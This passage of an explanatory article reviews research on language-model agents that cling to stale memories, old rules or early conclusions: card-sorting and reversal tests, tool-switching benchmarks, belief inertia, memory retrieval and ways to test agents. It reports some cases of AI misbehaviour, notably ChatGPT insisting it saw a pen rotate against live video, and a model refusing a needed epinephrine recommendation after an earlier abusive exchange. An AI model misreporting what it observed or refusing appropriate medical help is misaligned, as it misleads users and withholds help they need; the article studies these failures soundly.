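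Revocation depends on accurate keys. When the researchers corrupted 20% of them in the main experiment, success fell from 0.950 to 0.777. On questions that required combining several facts, revocation scored 0.040 and keeping everything scored 0.080. With a very long history, revocation scored 0 and keeping everything scored 0.350. Revocation would also miss the broken leg, because an injury and a commute would normally have different keys, so nothing filed under one would count against the other.

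### Which models these tests cover

Sun and He tested the newest language models in these five studies, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. The newest models tested on the lake were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and GLM-5.1, but the most dramatic result there came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Hu and Ramachandran's models had at most 8 billion parameters. None of the studies tested the flagship models of autumn 2026, so their scores don't show how often those models would follow a stale memory.

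A model's general strength doesn't determine how well it handles these contradictions either. GPT-5.4 scored half as high on STALE as Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller open model. GLM-5.1 was among the best at crossing the lake from text but the worst of the four main models at auditing notes from a picture. Larger Qwen3 models were better at ignoring a plain stale note but easier to mislead with a newer date.

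## Keeping to a routine or belief after the evidence turns

The agent on the frozen lake had stale notes in its memory before it took its first step. An agent can also get stuck on something it did or concluded minutes earlier in the same task, often when it already has evidence that it should change course.

In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments on this in people, who had to measure out an amount of water with three jars. Suppose jar A holds 21 units, jar B holds 127, jar C holds 3, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice: 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. After several problems that all had the solution B − A − 2C, people met problems like these:

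- A = 23, B = 49, C = 3, target 20. The practised method works (49 − 23 − 6 = 20), but it is quicker to fill A and pour off C (23 − 3 = 20).
- A = 28, B = 76, C = 3, target 25. The practised method gives 42, while A − C gives 25.

People who had practised the long method on the jar problems tended to keep using it when both methods worked, and many got stuck when only the short one did. People without the practice usually found the short method. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. Outcome devaluation changes what a result is worth, whereas the jar problems change which method is best for reaching it. When both methods work, checking the answers alone won't reveal the effect, because the long method also gives the right answer, with some extra pouring.

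### A rule that changes without warning

A jar problem gives the solver all the necessary information, but in the Wisconsin card-sorting test, which dates from 1948, the player must discover a hidden rule from feedback. Each card shows symbols that vary in colour, shape and number. The player matches it to one of four other cards and learns only whether the match was correct. After the player has sorted correctly by colour for a while, the experimenter switches the rule to shape without saying so. A player who keeps sorting by colour despite being told "incorrect" is perseverating, which means continuing a choice or rule after feedback shows that it no longer works.

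Even a perfect player makes some errors. Suppose a card's colour, shape and number always point to three different matches. The player can discover a rule change only by following the old rule and making an error. Two candidate rules then remain, and the player tries the wrong one half the time. A perfect player therefore makes 1.5 errors on average after each rule change.

Reversal tests add chance. One option might pay out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the two swap, so a single loss is only weak evidence of a swap. If a player is 95% sure that option A is better, one loss on A should lower that to 83%, a second to 54%, and a third to 23%. Choosing A twice more after the first loss is therefore reasonable, not perseveration.

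### Language models sorting cards

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five language models and 120 people a 64-round card-sorting test. The sorting rule changed after eight correct matches in a row. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made more correct matches than people and came close to the best possible strategy. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as people. The models had an advantage because every prompt listed their earlier choices and results, while people had to remember theirs.

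Most of the errors the four better models made were perseverative, while people made more errors of other kinds. Li and colleagues seem to count every error made by applying the old rule as perseverative, including the unavoidable one that reveals the change. By that count, a perfect player makes on average one perseverative error per change and half an error of any other kind, so the models' mix of errors is roughly what perfect play would produce and doesn't necessarily show that they were rigid.

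Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported a less favorable result in *Reflection-Bench*. They tested 16 models, mostly from 2024, on 72 rounds each. The rule changed every 12 rounds, whether or not the model had learned it. The table shows the average accuracy under each rule.

| Rounds | Rule | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–12 | shape | 80% |
| 13–24 | colour | 44% |
| 25–36 | number | 26% |
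| 37–48 | shape | 76% |
| 49–60 | colour | 47% |
| 61–72 | number | 45% |

A perfect player would average about 88% after a change. Many models kept going back to sorting by shape, which the researchers call a "shape sink". In rounds 25 to 36, the previous rule was colour, so these models were returning to the first rule they had learned rather than the most recent one. They may also have preferred shape from the start. Shape was always the first rule, and it comes first in the sample card description, "triangle green 4".

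The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the low averages in Reflection-Bench mostly reflect weaker models. Its best models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were right 81% of the time, not far below the perfect player.

Newer models have improved on this when the cards are described in text. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that the top models matched or exceeded a group of 11 people. When the cards were shown as pictures, weaker models often drifted away from the right rule after finding it, or went back to a rule that feedback had already excluded. The researchers measured this second error by counting how often a model chose a rule that had been excluded since the correct rule last changed. This is a better measure of perseveration because it leaves out the unavoidable first error after a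 change.

A low rate of perseverative errors, in which a player sticks to an old rule, isn't always a good sign. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested small models that return a choice in a single step. One model, Laya, made perseverative errors on 15% of trials, compared with 29% for Llama 3.1 8B. But Laya was right on only 25% of trials, the same as random guessing, while Llama was right on 31%. Random guessing produces few perseverative errors because it doesn't follow any rule. People were right on half the trials. Claude models that reasoned before answering were right about 65% of the time on a small subset of 74 choices, so the text version of the task was not the obstacle.

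### Failing to reverse

Reflection-Bench's reversal test swapped the payout rates of two options, 80% and 20%, after 20 rounds. The five models with the lowest scores failed to adapt. Most of the others followed a simple rule of repeating a choice after a win and switching after a loss.

Staying after a win and switching after a loss can also be a rigid routine, though it looks flexible. In another test, one option won and the other lost, and they swapped every two rounds. An agent following this rule soon falls into a cycle of losing one round and winning the next. It wins half the time, the same as guessing, while an agent that learned the pattern could win every round. None of the 16 models learned it in 20 blocks.

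Predicting choices well doesn't guarantee adapting well. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. Centaur predicted a simple simulated learner's choices, one at a time, better than Llama, the model it was built from. It then played by itself for 100 rounds, with the rewards reversed halfway through. In some runs, it never switched away from the option that had stopped giving rewards. Llama adapted more reliably. Copycat driving policies showed the same gap between predicting recorded actions and acting on their own.

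An agent can also adjust its estimates without changing what it does. In one of Hou's tests, Minitaur, a small model related to Centaur, chose the same option on all 800 trials, through every reversal, while the probability it assigned to that option varied between 0.56 and 0.93.

### Solved examples that narrow the search

In *MemTrapBench*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave language models problems close to the jar problems. In one example, the model has to make 24 from four numbers. Its conversation history contains rounds solved with ordinary arithmetic, such as (6 × 8) / (8 − 6) = 24. The new numbers are 4, 1, 1 and 1, which can't make 24 using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The solution uses a factorial, 4! × 1 × 1 × 1 = 24, where 4! means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Gemini 3 Flash found this solution when it didn't have the history, but kept trying ordinary arithmetic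 when it did. The researchers call this reasoning fixation.

One objection to this example is that the usual version of the game allows only the four basic operations, so a model could reasonably infer from the earlier rounds that factorials are against the rules. But that doesn't explain every failure. Given 0, 2, 2 and 8, the model with the history claimed that 8 × (2 + 2) − 0 is 24, when it is 32.

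The benchmark has 1,050 cases, each a conversation of 18 to 40 turns that leads up to a question the model could answer without the earlier turns. A language model scores the answers for correctness, format, relevance and efficiency. With the full history, the average score fell from 85% to 61% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 82% to 71% for Qwen3-30B, an open model. On problems like the number game, Gemini's score fell from 71% to 44%.

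Long conversations can make models worse for many reasons, so the researchers also tried histories that didn't establish a misleading routine. On a set of questions where the task changed partway through, such as from filling in a strict template to answering a quick question, Gemini scored 92% with no history and 94% with a harmless one. Its score fell to 31% with a history that established a misleading routine, so the drop came from the history's content rather than its length.

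An agent can also treat a past failure as a precedent. In one conversation, a user abuses the model for recommending epinephrine to a child with a rare condition that makes the drug dangerous. The model later refuses to recommend it for a different, otherwise healthy child who needs it for a severe allergic reaction. In cases like this, removing the abuse but keeping the medical facts raised the share of correct answers from 66% to 91%.

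Wang and colleagues designed the histories to mislead, so these scores don't show how often ordinary conversations mislead a model. Prompting Gemini to check for such traps before using its memory raised its score with one memory system by about 15 points, roughly to its level without a memory.

### Seeing the knife and still looking for it

Sometimes an agent holds on to a belief about its surroundings rather than a method. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in ALFWorld, a text game set in a house, that arrives at a table with a knife on it. The agent then thinks it still needs to find a knife and goes to search elsewhere.

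To find out what such an agent believes, the researchers add a yes-or-no question to its history, such as "Is the key currently in the box?" They then read the scores that the language model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word. Some questions invite a "yes" whatever the history, so they subtract the result for the same question with no history:

belief = (yes − no, with history) − (yes − no, without history)

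If the true answer is "no", the researchers reverse the sign, so that a positive value always means a correct belief. Suppose the key is in the box, and "yes" leads "no" by 1.5 with the history and by 2.0 without it. The belief is then 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5, which counts as wrong because the history has pushed the model towards "no". The model would still answer "yes" if asked, so a slightly negative value needn't mean a wrong answer. They report, however, that the measure correlates with the agents' behaviour.

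Researchers collected 100 cases in which an agent had neglected a new observation in its reasoning, and measured the agent's belief at three moments. Before the agent acted, the measured value was close to zero. After it acted but before it saw the result, it held a strong and incorrect belief. After it saw the result, the belief improved slightly but stayed wrong. The researchers call this belief inertia. The persisting belief was only one step old and came from what the agent expected its action to do.

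The researchers picked these cases because the agents neglected what they saw, so it isn't surprising that the beliefs stayed wrong. The experiment helps show when the error arose, but not how often observations fail to change an agent's beliefs.

Wang and colleagues then added a description of the true state of the world to the history. The agents' beliefs became correct, and they completed many more of the tasks. The researchers conclude that the agents could reason well enough once they had the right belief. They may be right, but the description can include things the agent had not observed, and it comes just before the agent chooses. Repeating the original observation in the same place would be a fairer test of whether the agent had merely failed to take it in.

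The proposed remedy is called estimate-verify-update. After each action, the model writes down what it expected to happen, compares that with what it observed, and writes an updated account of the world before choosing its next action. The table shows success rates on tasks that the trained models had not seen in training. ScienceWorld is the text game of school science experiments.

| Agent | ALFWorld, without and with the remedy | ScienceWorld, without and with the remedy |
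| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted to reason before acting | 47.6% → 49.8% | 57.8% → 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on demonstrations | 50.7% → 56.7% | 13.7% → 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement learning | 70.8% → 79.1% | 52.8% → 70.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained by reinforcement learning | 44.0% → 49.3% | 42.9% → 50.3% |

The large gains all come from models with at most 3 billion parameters. DeepSeek V3.2, which is far larger and already wrote out its reasoning, gained only two or three points here. The remedy may matter less for strong models, or it may need training to work well.

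It's also unclear which part of the remedy helps. According to the published formulas, the model has already received the new observation when it writes down its expectation, so the expectation is not a real prediction. The remedy also makes the model write more before acting and gives it a short account of the world to carry forward, and either of those could help without the comparison.

### When a tool quietly stops working

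An agent's routine is often its choice of tools. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tests what happens when the tools an agent has been using stop working during a session. The agent schedules meetings and has three groups of tools, A, B and C, that do the same job under different names. Only one group works at a time. The others return only a failure message, and the agent gets no warning when the working group changes.

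Group A works for the first 15 turns, then B takes over. After turn 40, Ye copies the session into three branches: A works again in one, B keeps working in another as a control, and C works for the first time in the third. After turn 65, the A and C branches each split into three. This gives nine endpoints, three before the second split and six after it. Because the branches share the same history up to the split, any average difference between them afterwards should come from the change itself.

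The main score, set-shifting accuracy, starts from the share of the agent's calls that go to the working group after each change. Multiplying these shares together gives

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × …

An agent that calls only the right group on every turn scores 1. An agent that calls the right group and a wrong group on every turn has a share of 0.5 each time, and scores 0.25 after two changes. Ye separately measures completion, the share of turns on which the agent calls at least one working tool and does everything else the task requires.

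The table shows both measures after turn 40, averaged over 16 runs per model.

| Model | B keeps working | A works again | C works for the first time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Φ 0.28, completes 98% | Φ 0.27, completes 100% | Φ 0.14, completes 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Φ 0.82, completes 94% | Φ 0.41, completes 75% | Φ 0.38, completes 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Φ 0.22, completes 100% | Φ 0.31, completes 99% | Φ 0.06, completes 60% |
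| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Φ 0.64, completes 80% | Φ 0.45, completes 74% | Φ 0.15, completes 39% |

GPT-5.5's scores of 0.27 and 0.14 don't by themselves show severe perseveration, because it scored 0.28 even in the control, where nothing changed at turn 40. It was calling several groups at once, and one of them usually worked. This wastes calls but protects the agent against a tool that fails without warning. GPT-5.5 did have some trouble when C took over, completing 11 percentage points fewer turns than in the control.

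DeepSeek V4 Pro, by contrast, tended to commit to one group and either stayed with the working one or missed it almost entirely. It scored twice as high in the control as after a change, which is much better evidence that it was stuck.

A better score after a change can also mislead. In the last stretch, MiMo-V2.5 sent 82% of its calls to the working group when A had come back, but only 40% when B had kept working. An agent that always tried A first and used B as a fallback would produce this pattern. It would seem to have adapted to A's return because it had never stopped trying A first.

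The way the tools were described also affected the scores. In a separate task, Ye presented five groups of cloud-storage tools either as parts of one service or as competing providers. GPT-5.5 called all five groups on every turn when they were described as parts of one service, but little more than one per turn when they were described as competitors. Its score was 0 with the first description and 0.28 with the second.

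### Telling the agent to switch

Ye then added an instruction to reuse the last tool that succeeded and switch groups after a failure. The figures are averages over all nine endpoints.

| Model | Φ without the instruction | Φ with the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |

Much of this increase for GPT-5.5 must come from calling fewer groups at once, because it was already completing most of its tasks. But it also became more reliable. When C was the working group, the share of turns on which GPT-5.5 missed C altogether fell from 18% to zero, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's share fell from 36% to zero.

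The instruction barely helped the other two models. MiMo-V2.5 missed group C on 44% of turns with the instruction, up from 34% without it. These models were given both the feedback and the right response to it, so a lack of information didn't cause the misses.

The instruction suits this test because a failure here always means the group isn't working. Real tools sometimes fail briefly and then recover, much as the better option in the reversal test still loses one time in five. An agent that switched after every failure would often leave a good tool for a bad one.

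### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent's session history contains its mistakes as well as its routines. Sinha and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier mistakes. Ye mentions a similar finding by Wilson Lee, that an agent that departed once from the right sequence of tool calls was more likely to do so again on the next call.

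This differs from perseveration because the new mistakes can be different from the earlier ones. A plausible explanation is that a language model continues a text in keeping with what came before, so earlier mistakes make another one more likely. Small effects add up over a long task. If an agent errs on 1% of steps until its first error and on 5% afterwards, it averages about 2.5 errors in 100 steps, compared with one if the rate had stayed at 1%.

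Clustered errors are weak evidence that an agent is carrying earlier mistakes forward, since hard tasks also produce more errors throughout. A better test is to plant mistakes in the agent's history and leave the task unchanged. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, where they started agents with steps from earlier failed runs. This had little effect on success in routine computational tasks, such as predicting the properties of materials. But a failed run may begin with good steps, so the result doesn't rule out the effect.

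### Agents that disregard their own experiments

That study mainly examined whether agents doing scientific work use the evidence they gather. It covered more than 25,000 runs in eight areas, from running simulations to working out which ions are in a solution. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the steps in all the agents' written records as hypotheses, tests, evidence, changes of belief and so on, and marked which steps drew on which others.

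In 68% of the labelled records, an agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 71%, it never updated a belief, and in 53% it stated a hypothesis that it didn't test. An agent revised a belief because evidence contradicted it in only 26% of the records.

Science News covered the study in *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, which gives the number of labelled tasks as 619. The article also says that agents successfully used contradictory evidence 26% of the time, but the study's 26% is a share of all records, including any in which no evidence contradicted the agent. The share of contradictions that led to a revision could be much higher.

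The 68% figure also needs careful interpretation. Ríos-García and colleagues found unused evidence in 82% of records of routine computational work and in 60% of records where the agent had to form and test hypotheses. In routine work, much of what an agent receives may only confirm that a step ran correctly and need no response. A record also counts as having unused evidence even if the agent left only one result unused. The 60% is more worrying than the 82% because testing hypotheses depends on using the evidence. An agent can identify unknown ions, for example, only by using test results.

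The labels also have limits. One of the models under test produced them, and it could judge only what the agents wrote down, so it might have missed results that an agent took into account without mentioning. But the agents also scored poorly where evidence mattered most. Even the best combination of model and software scored below 60% on the broadest versions of identifying ions and working out molecular structures.

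Science News describes a YouTuber who asked ChatGPT what would happen if he held a pen level with both hands and let go of one end. ChatGPT predicted that the free end would drop. When he tried it on live video, the pen stayed level, but ChatGPT still said it had seen the pen rotate. The article rules out a vision problem because the chatbots could identify the pen's colour and brand. But recognising a pen is easier than following its movement, so ChatGPT may have had no clear observation to set against its prediction.

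Researchers disagree about whether better software around the model would help. Ríos-García and colleagues tried two common designs and found that the choice between them accounted for only 1.5% of the variation in success that their analysis explained, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. They conclude that such software can't fix the problem and that developers need to train models to reason better. However, neither design required the agent to state its beliefs and revise them. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) tested a protocol that does. An ordinary planning agent went from hypotheses to tests and often to evidence, but then moved on to new hypotheses or tests without ever stating an updated belief. Under the protocol, the agent linked every change of belief to a particular piece of evidence. This makes its reasoning much easier to check, though an agent could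 keep such a record without using it to make decisions.

Current models seem able to revise beliefs well when that is the task. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, had models classify invented proteins from a series of measurements and compared their stated probabilities with those given by Bayes' rule. Models that answered without reasoning first generally broke the rule. Modern reasoning models followed it exactly in the simpler cases and stayed consistent over more than ten measurements. When they could also run code, they came close to the right answer even in cases with no exact formula. But Filbry and colleagues gave the models the starting probabilities and asked for new ones after each round of evidence, whereas the agents identifying ions had to recognise for themselves that a result should change their beliefs.

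## How to test which kind of agent you have

A tester can't use success rates alone to distinguish an agent that weighs the evidence from one that repeats an old conclusion, so the tester has to change something and see whether the agent's choice changes too. Five changes are useful, and each gives different information.

### Five things to change

The obvious test is to change the environment without updating the agent's memory. For example, the tester closes door B while the robot's log still lists it as "open", then counts how often the robot heads for the door anyway. The share of trials in which it does is called the stale-value reliance. A low share could mean that the robot weighs its log against its camera, or that it never reads the log. A high share doesn't show where the robot got the outdated claim or whether it saw the closed door.

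To check whether the log is responsible for the robot's behavior, the tester can change the log without changing the world. The tester leaves door B open and edits its entry to "closed". The camera still shows an open door, so if the robot now takes the long way round, the edit caused the detour. If a robot that drives at closed doors doesn't respond to the edit, its belief is probably stored in its weights or session history instead. The tester can also edit an entry about a door that the camera can't see, to distinguish a sensible robot, which will follow the entry, from one that never reads its log.

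Removing the agent's memory log shows what it can do from its observations alone. For a language model, this also shortens the prompt, which can itself affect the answer, so a careful tester adds a condition that replaces the log with the same amount of irrelevant text.

The tester can also keep the current observation fixed and change the history, as Chuang and colleagues did when they gave a driving network a false history of standing still. The past often carries real information, so a changed choice isn't always a fault, but two histories that lead to the same belief state should lead to the same choice. Suppose the robot looks twice in quick succession with the poor camera from the first section, and gets one "open" and one "closed". "Open" multiplies the odds that the door is open by 3, and "closed" halves them. From even odds, the robot ends at 1.5 to 1, or 60%, whichever reading came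 first. If it drives after "closed, open" but stops after "open, closed", it is responding to the order of the readings, which carries no information here.

Finally, the tester can change only the value of an outcome, as in the devaluation experiments with rats. The doors and the log stay the same, but the room behind door B is now off limits. Like the rats, the robot has to learn this away from the door and take the test without feedback. The tester should also choose a change the robot hasn't practised, since a fixed rule can look like planning in the two-step task.

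### Two robots that both score 95%

Here is an invented scorecard for two robots, X and Y. On each trip, the robot looks at door B once and then chooses either the short route through it or the longer route around it.

| Condition | What the tester counts | Robot X | Robot Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing changed | takes the best route | 95% | 95% |
| Door B closed, log reads "open" | heads for door B | 5% | 90% |
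| Door B open, log edited to "closed" | takes the long way | 7% | 88% |
| Entry edited for a door out of sight | follows the entry | 91% | 90% |
| Log removed, door B closed half the time | takes the best route | 94% | 93% |
| Same view and log, different earlier trips | route depends on the earlier trips | 3% | 6% |
| Room behind door B off limits | heads for door B | 85% | 92% |

Robot Y drives at closed doors or detours around open ones, depending on its log. It chooses well when it has no log, so it can read its camera. Correcting the log would help it, but starting a new session wouldn't help much, because its earlier trips hardly affect its choices.

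Robot X relies on its log for the door it can't see and its camera for the door it can, as a robot that weighs past conclusions against current observations should. But on 85% of trips, it still heads for a room that is off limits. If it can correctly identify which rooms are off limits, it has the new information but isn't using it to choose a route. Robot X's beliefs about doors are up to date, but it still values routes based on past conclusions. Testing it only by closing doors would not have revealed this.

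### How many trials it takes

Five trials per robot are enough to tell 5% reliance from 90%. Smaller differences need far more. The usual standard allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For two rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the number of trials needed in each condition is about

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

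For rates of 5% and 20%, p̄ is 0.125, and the two terms in the brackets are 0.917 and 0.383. Squaring their sum gives 1.69, and dividing that by 0.15² gives about 75 trials per condition. Telling 5% from 10% takes about 435 trials per condition. At 75 trips per row, the scorecard above needs at least 525 trips for each robot.

The trials also have to be independent. Fifteen situations repeated five times give less information than 75 different ones. If the robot discovers on one trip that its log is wrong, it may distrust the log on the next, so the tester should restore its memory between trips. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models on Dynamic Tasks*, Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2025) similarly cleared a language model's reflections on its own play before each new episode, but they did so because the more profitable of two slot machines might have changed.

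### Other explanations for the same score

A robot may head for a closed door because it didn't see that the door was closed. Suppose it recognises a closed door in 60% of images and relies on its log otherwise. Its stale-value reliance will be 40%, even though it goes by the image rather than the log whenever it recognises that the door is closed. The tester can check for recognition failures by showing the robot the same images without the log and asking about the door. A language-model agent may also have failed because its search returned the wrong entry, so the tester needs a record of what the agent received.

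Trusting the log may also have been reasonable, which a tester can easily overlook, as in the invented scorecard. Robot Y mostly follows its log and is right on 95% of ordinary trips, so the log is probably right about 95% of the time. Its camera alone finds the best route 93% of the time. If the two sources err independently, the log is right about 59% of the time when they conflict on ordinary days. Robot Y was therefore right to follow its log until the doors started closing, and on its first test trip it could not have known that they had.

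The tester can settle the question by making the log gradually less reliable and showing the robot evidence of this, for example by letting it find errors in the log on several trips. A robot that weighs its sources will at some point start trusting its camera instead, ideally once the camera is more reliable than the log. If robot Y's reliance on the log stays at 90% when half the entries are wrong, it is following precedent without checking.

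The instructions can reveal what is being tested. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) warned their agents in the prompt that the world could change and that observations could mislead. The game's event log also recorded some of the changes. An agent that adapts under those conditions may not notice a change without such hints. Running the test with and without the warning would show how much the warning matters, and mixing in ordinary trials keeps the agent from learning that every entry is suspect.

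An agent can also avoid errors by hedging, as GPT-5.5 did in the set-shifting test. The score should penalize hedging, because a robot that stops at every door has a stale-value reliance of zero but delivers no parcels. If a right choice earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and asking a person always gives the right answer but deducts 0.2 points, the robot should ask only when its chance of being right is below 80%.

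### Did the search fail or the reader?

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) separately tests an agent's memory search and its reasoning about the results, using 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for. The memory receives "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and later "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". The question is which team he plays for now. Both statements match the question about equally well, so a search based on similarity does not favor the newer one.

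On the 468 facts kept for testing, this kind of search put the current statement first 46.4% of the time, an outdated one 53.0% of the time, and a statement about something else 0.6% of the time. A test that scored answers only as right or wrong would have counted outdated and off-topic statements as the same error, although they need different fixes.

Two language models, Qwen2.5-14B and GLM-4.6, then answered the questions using the first five results. Without any results, Qwen2.5-14B was right 8.8% of the time and GLM-4.6 was right 24.4% of the time, so they knew few of the answers already. Each pair of figures in the table lists Qwen2.5-14B first.

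| Memory | Current fact ranked first | Old and new facts both in the first five | Right answers without dates | Right answers with dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps everything, ranks by similarity | 46.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% / 61.1% | 95.9% / 95.7% |
| Same, but puts the newer of the top two first | 92.5% | 97.4% | 32.9% / 67.7% | 95.7% / 94.4% |
| Keeps everything, finds the subject and ranks by date | 98.9% | 99.8% | 32.7% / 68.4% | 98.3% / 95.7% |
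| Overwrites old facts, finds the subject and ranks by date | 98.9% | 0% | 98.3% / 97.9% | 98.3% / 97.2% |

The bottom two rows are a controlled comparison of two memories that returned the same statement first for all 468 questions and differed only in the results that followed. A test that checked only the first result would therefore rate them equally. Without dates, leaving the old facts in the results lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score by 65.6 percentage points and GLM-4.6's by 29.5 points.

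It would be wrong to blame the models' reasoning for this. A model that receives two contradictory statements without dates can only guess, unless it happens to know the answer or can make use of their order. Qwen2.5-14B does worse than a guess would, and order seems to be part of the reason. Putting the newer of the top two first made it 22.9 points less accurate than plain similarity search, but when Murshed reversed the order of those same results, it became 13.9 points more accurate. Once the results included dates, it answered almost every question correctly. The search had found the right fact and left out the information the model needed to recognise it. (The dates in this test were always correct, unlike some of those in Hu and Ramachandran's experiments.)

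Murshed also ran some existing memory systems on 150 of the facts. One of them, Graphiti, marked most outdated facts as invalid when new ones arrived, but its default search didn't use the marks. Graphiti ranked the current fact first 34.7% of the time with the default search and 83.3% when the search used the marks. A tester who saw only the agent's answers might have concluded that the agent wasn't updating its old facts.

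Test entries that all follow the same template can hide search faults. When every statement used the subject's full name, a memory that matched names exactly ranked the current fact first 97.2% of the time. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, it did so 16.9% of the time.

### One memory, two tasks

A memory can be true, current and relevant and still lead an agent to the wrong answer. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that remembers its user is a cardiologist. That memory should affect how the assistant explains a new treatment guideline, but not which treatment it recommends for a patient when the user prefers one and the patient's results favour another.

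One experiment compared answers with and without retrieved memory, using cases from three benchmarks in which the memory was accurate and relevant. Accuracy fell from 96.0% without the memory to 77.3% with it. Of the answers that were right without the memory, 19.4% became wrong with it, and all of these changed to the answer the memory favoured.

Ning and colleagues conclude that the memory itself, and not just the longer prompt, caused the errors. The direction of the errors supports this, but less strongly than it seems, because in a case built around a misleading memory, the obvious wrong answer is usually the one the memory points to. A model distracted by any extra text might choose it too. Irrelevant text of the same length would be a useful control. The sample may also be small, since the percentages are consistent with just 25 cases per benchmark and 14 changed answers in all.

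Their remedy keeps each memory fixed and varies the task. Before answering, the model generates several tasks in which the memory might come up, notes what the memory could and couldn't support in each, and uses these notes to limit the memory's influence on the current answer. They report that this made the use of memory more reliable across five memory systems. The generated tasks are only the model's guesses, but a tester can run real ones. Pairing a task where the memory should matter with one where it shouldn't also catches an agent that ignores its memory, which would choose the right treatment but explain the guideline to the cardiologist as if to a beginner.

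### Running a company into a downturn

All of these tests require the tester to know what to change. A simulated world that changes on its own can reveal problems nobody thought to test for, but the cause of a failure is then harder to identify.

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that runs the finances of a simulated lending company for 132 months. Each month the agent can look up information and then either close the books, request new funding, or do nothing. Closing the books is the only way to get an accurate picture of the company, and new funding takes one to six months to arrive. The company fails if it runs out of cash. Economic conditions are favorable at first and then worsen, and most failures happened around months 40 to 60.

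Few runs survived to the end. The paper reports 16%, though its figures for the eleven models average 19%. Two finance professionals who took the same test both survived, and they closed the books in 94% of months. GPT-5.4 explored the company's position at the start and never revisited its analysis. It reasoned from increasingly outdated data until month 27, then stopped engaging. Overall, it did nothing in 99% of months. Qwen3.5-397B never closed the books. It formed an optimistic plan in the first month and kept running forecasts that seemed to confirm it. The forecasts used the agent's own assumptions, so repeating them added no new evidence about the company.

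These two cases look very much like reliance on old conclusions. The survival rates are weaker evidence, because an agent can fail this test for many reasons. Llama-3.3-70B never requested funding and lasted 38 months on average, so a company whose manager does nothing fails at about that time whatever the manager believes. Most models also had only five runs. Qwen3.5-9B survived four of its five runs and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B survived only one, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five. A controlled version of the test could give the agent accurate accounts every month for free. If survival then rose, out-of-date information was part of the problem.

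### A grid with hidden rules

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's game has a smaller world but more kinds of change. The agent sees a five-by-five window of a grid and must collect three key fragments and then leave through a door. Some tiles follow a hidden rule. For instance, touching one may produce a key if the agent has plenty of energy, but a hazard if it has little energy and another hazard is nearby. Conditions shift every 25 steps, and the agent jumps to another place every 50. At step 100 its abilities change, which can make its moves fail more often.

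With all the disturbances switched on, Gemini 3 Pro won 50% of games on a six-by-six grid and 38% on a ten-by-ten grid, while GPT-5.2 won 48% and 26%. The models spent resources on extra information mostly in the first few steps, which would fit an agent that draws its map once and then relies on it. But each step shows the agent its surroundings for free, so it may have had less need to request more information.

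The win rates hardly test the change in the agent's own abilities. The four stronger models' winning games lasted between 23 and 85 steps on average, so most probably ended before step 100. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also tried one disturbance at a time and got surprising results. For example, GPT-5.2 won almost every game when it jumped every ten steps. But each of those results comes from five games, and three wins out of five would be compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 15% to 95%.

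### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests how agents cope with unfamiliar situations, using simple-looking puzzle games that come without rules or a stated goal. Stored strategies do badly on it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game using a harness that people had written for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what the model sees, including how much of its past.

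OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness kept a list of moves with brief notes but discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and dropped the oldest text when the record grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again on each turn. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and replaced the dropped text with summaries, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

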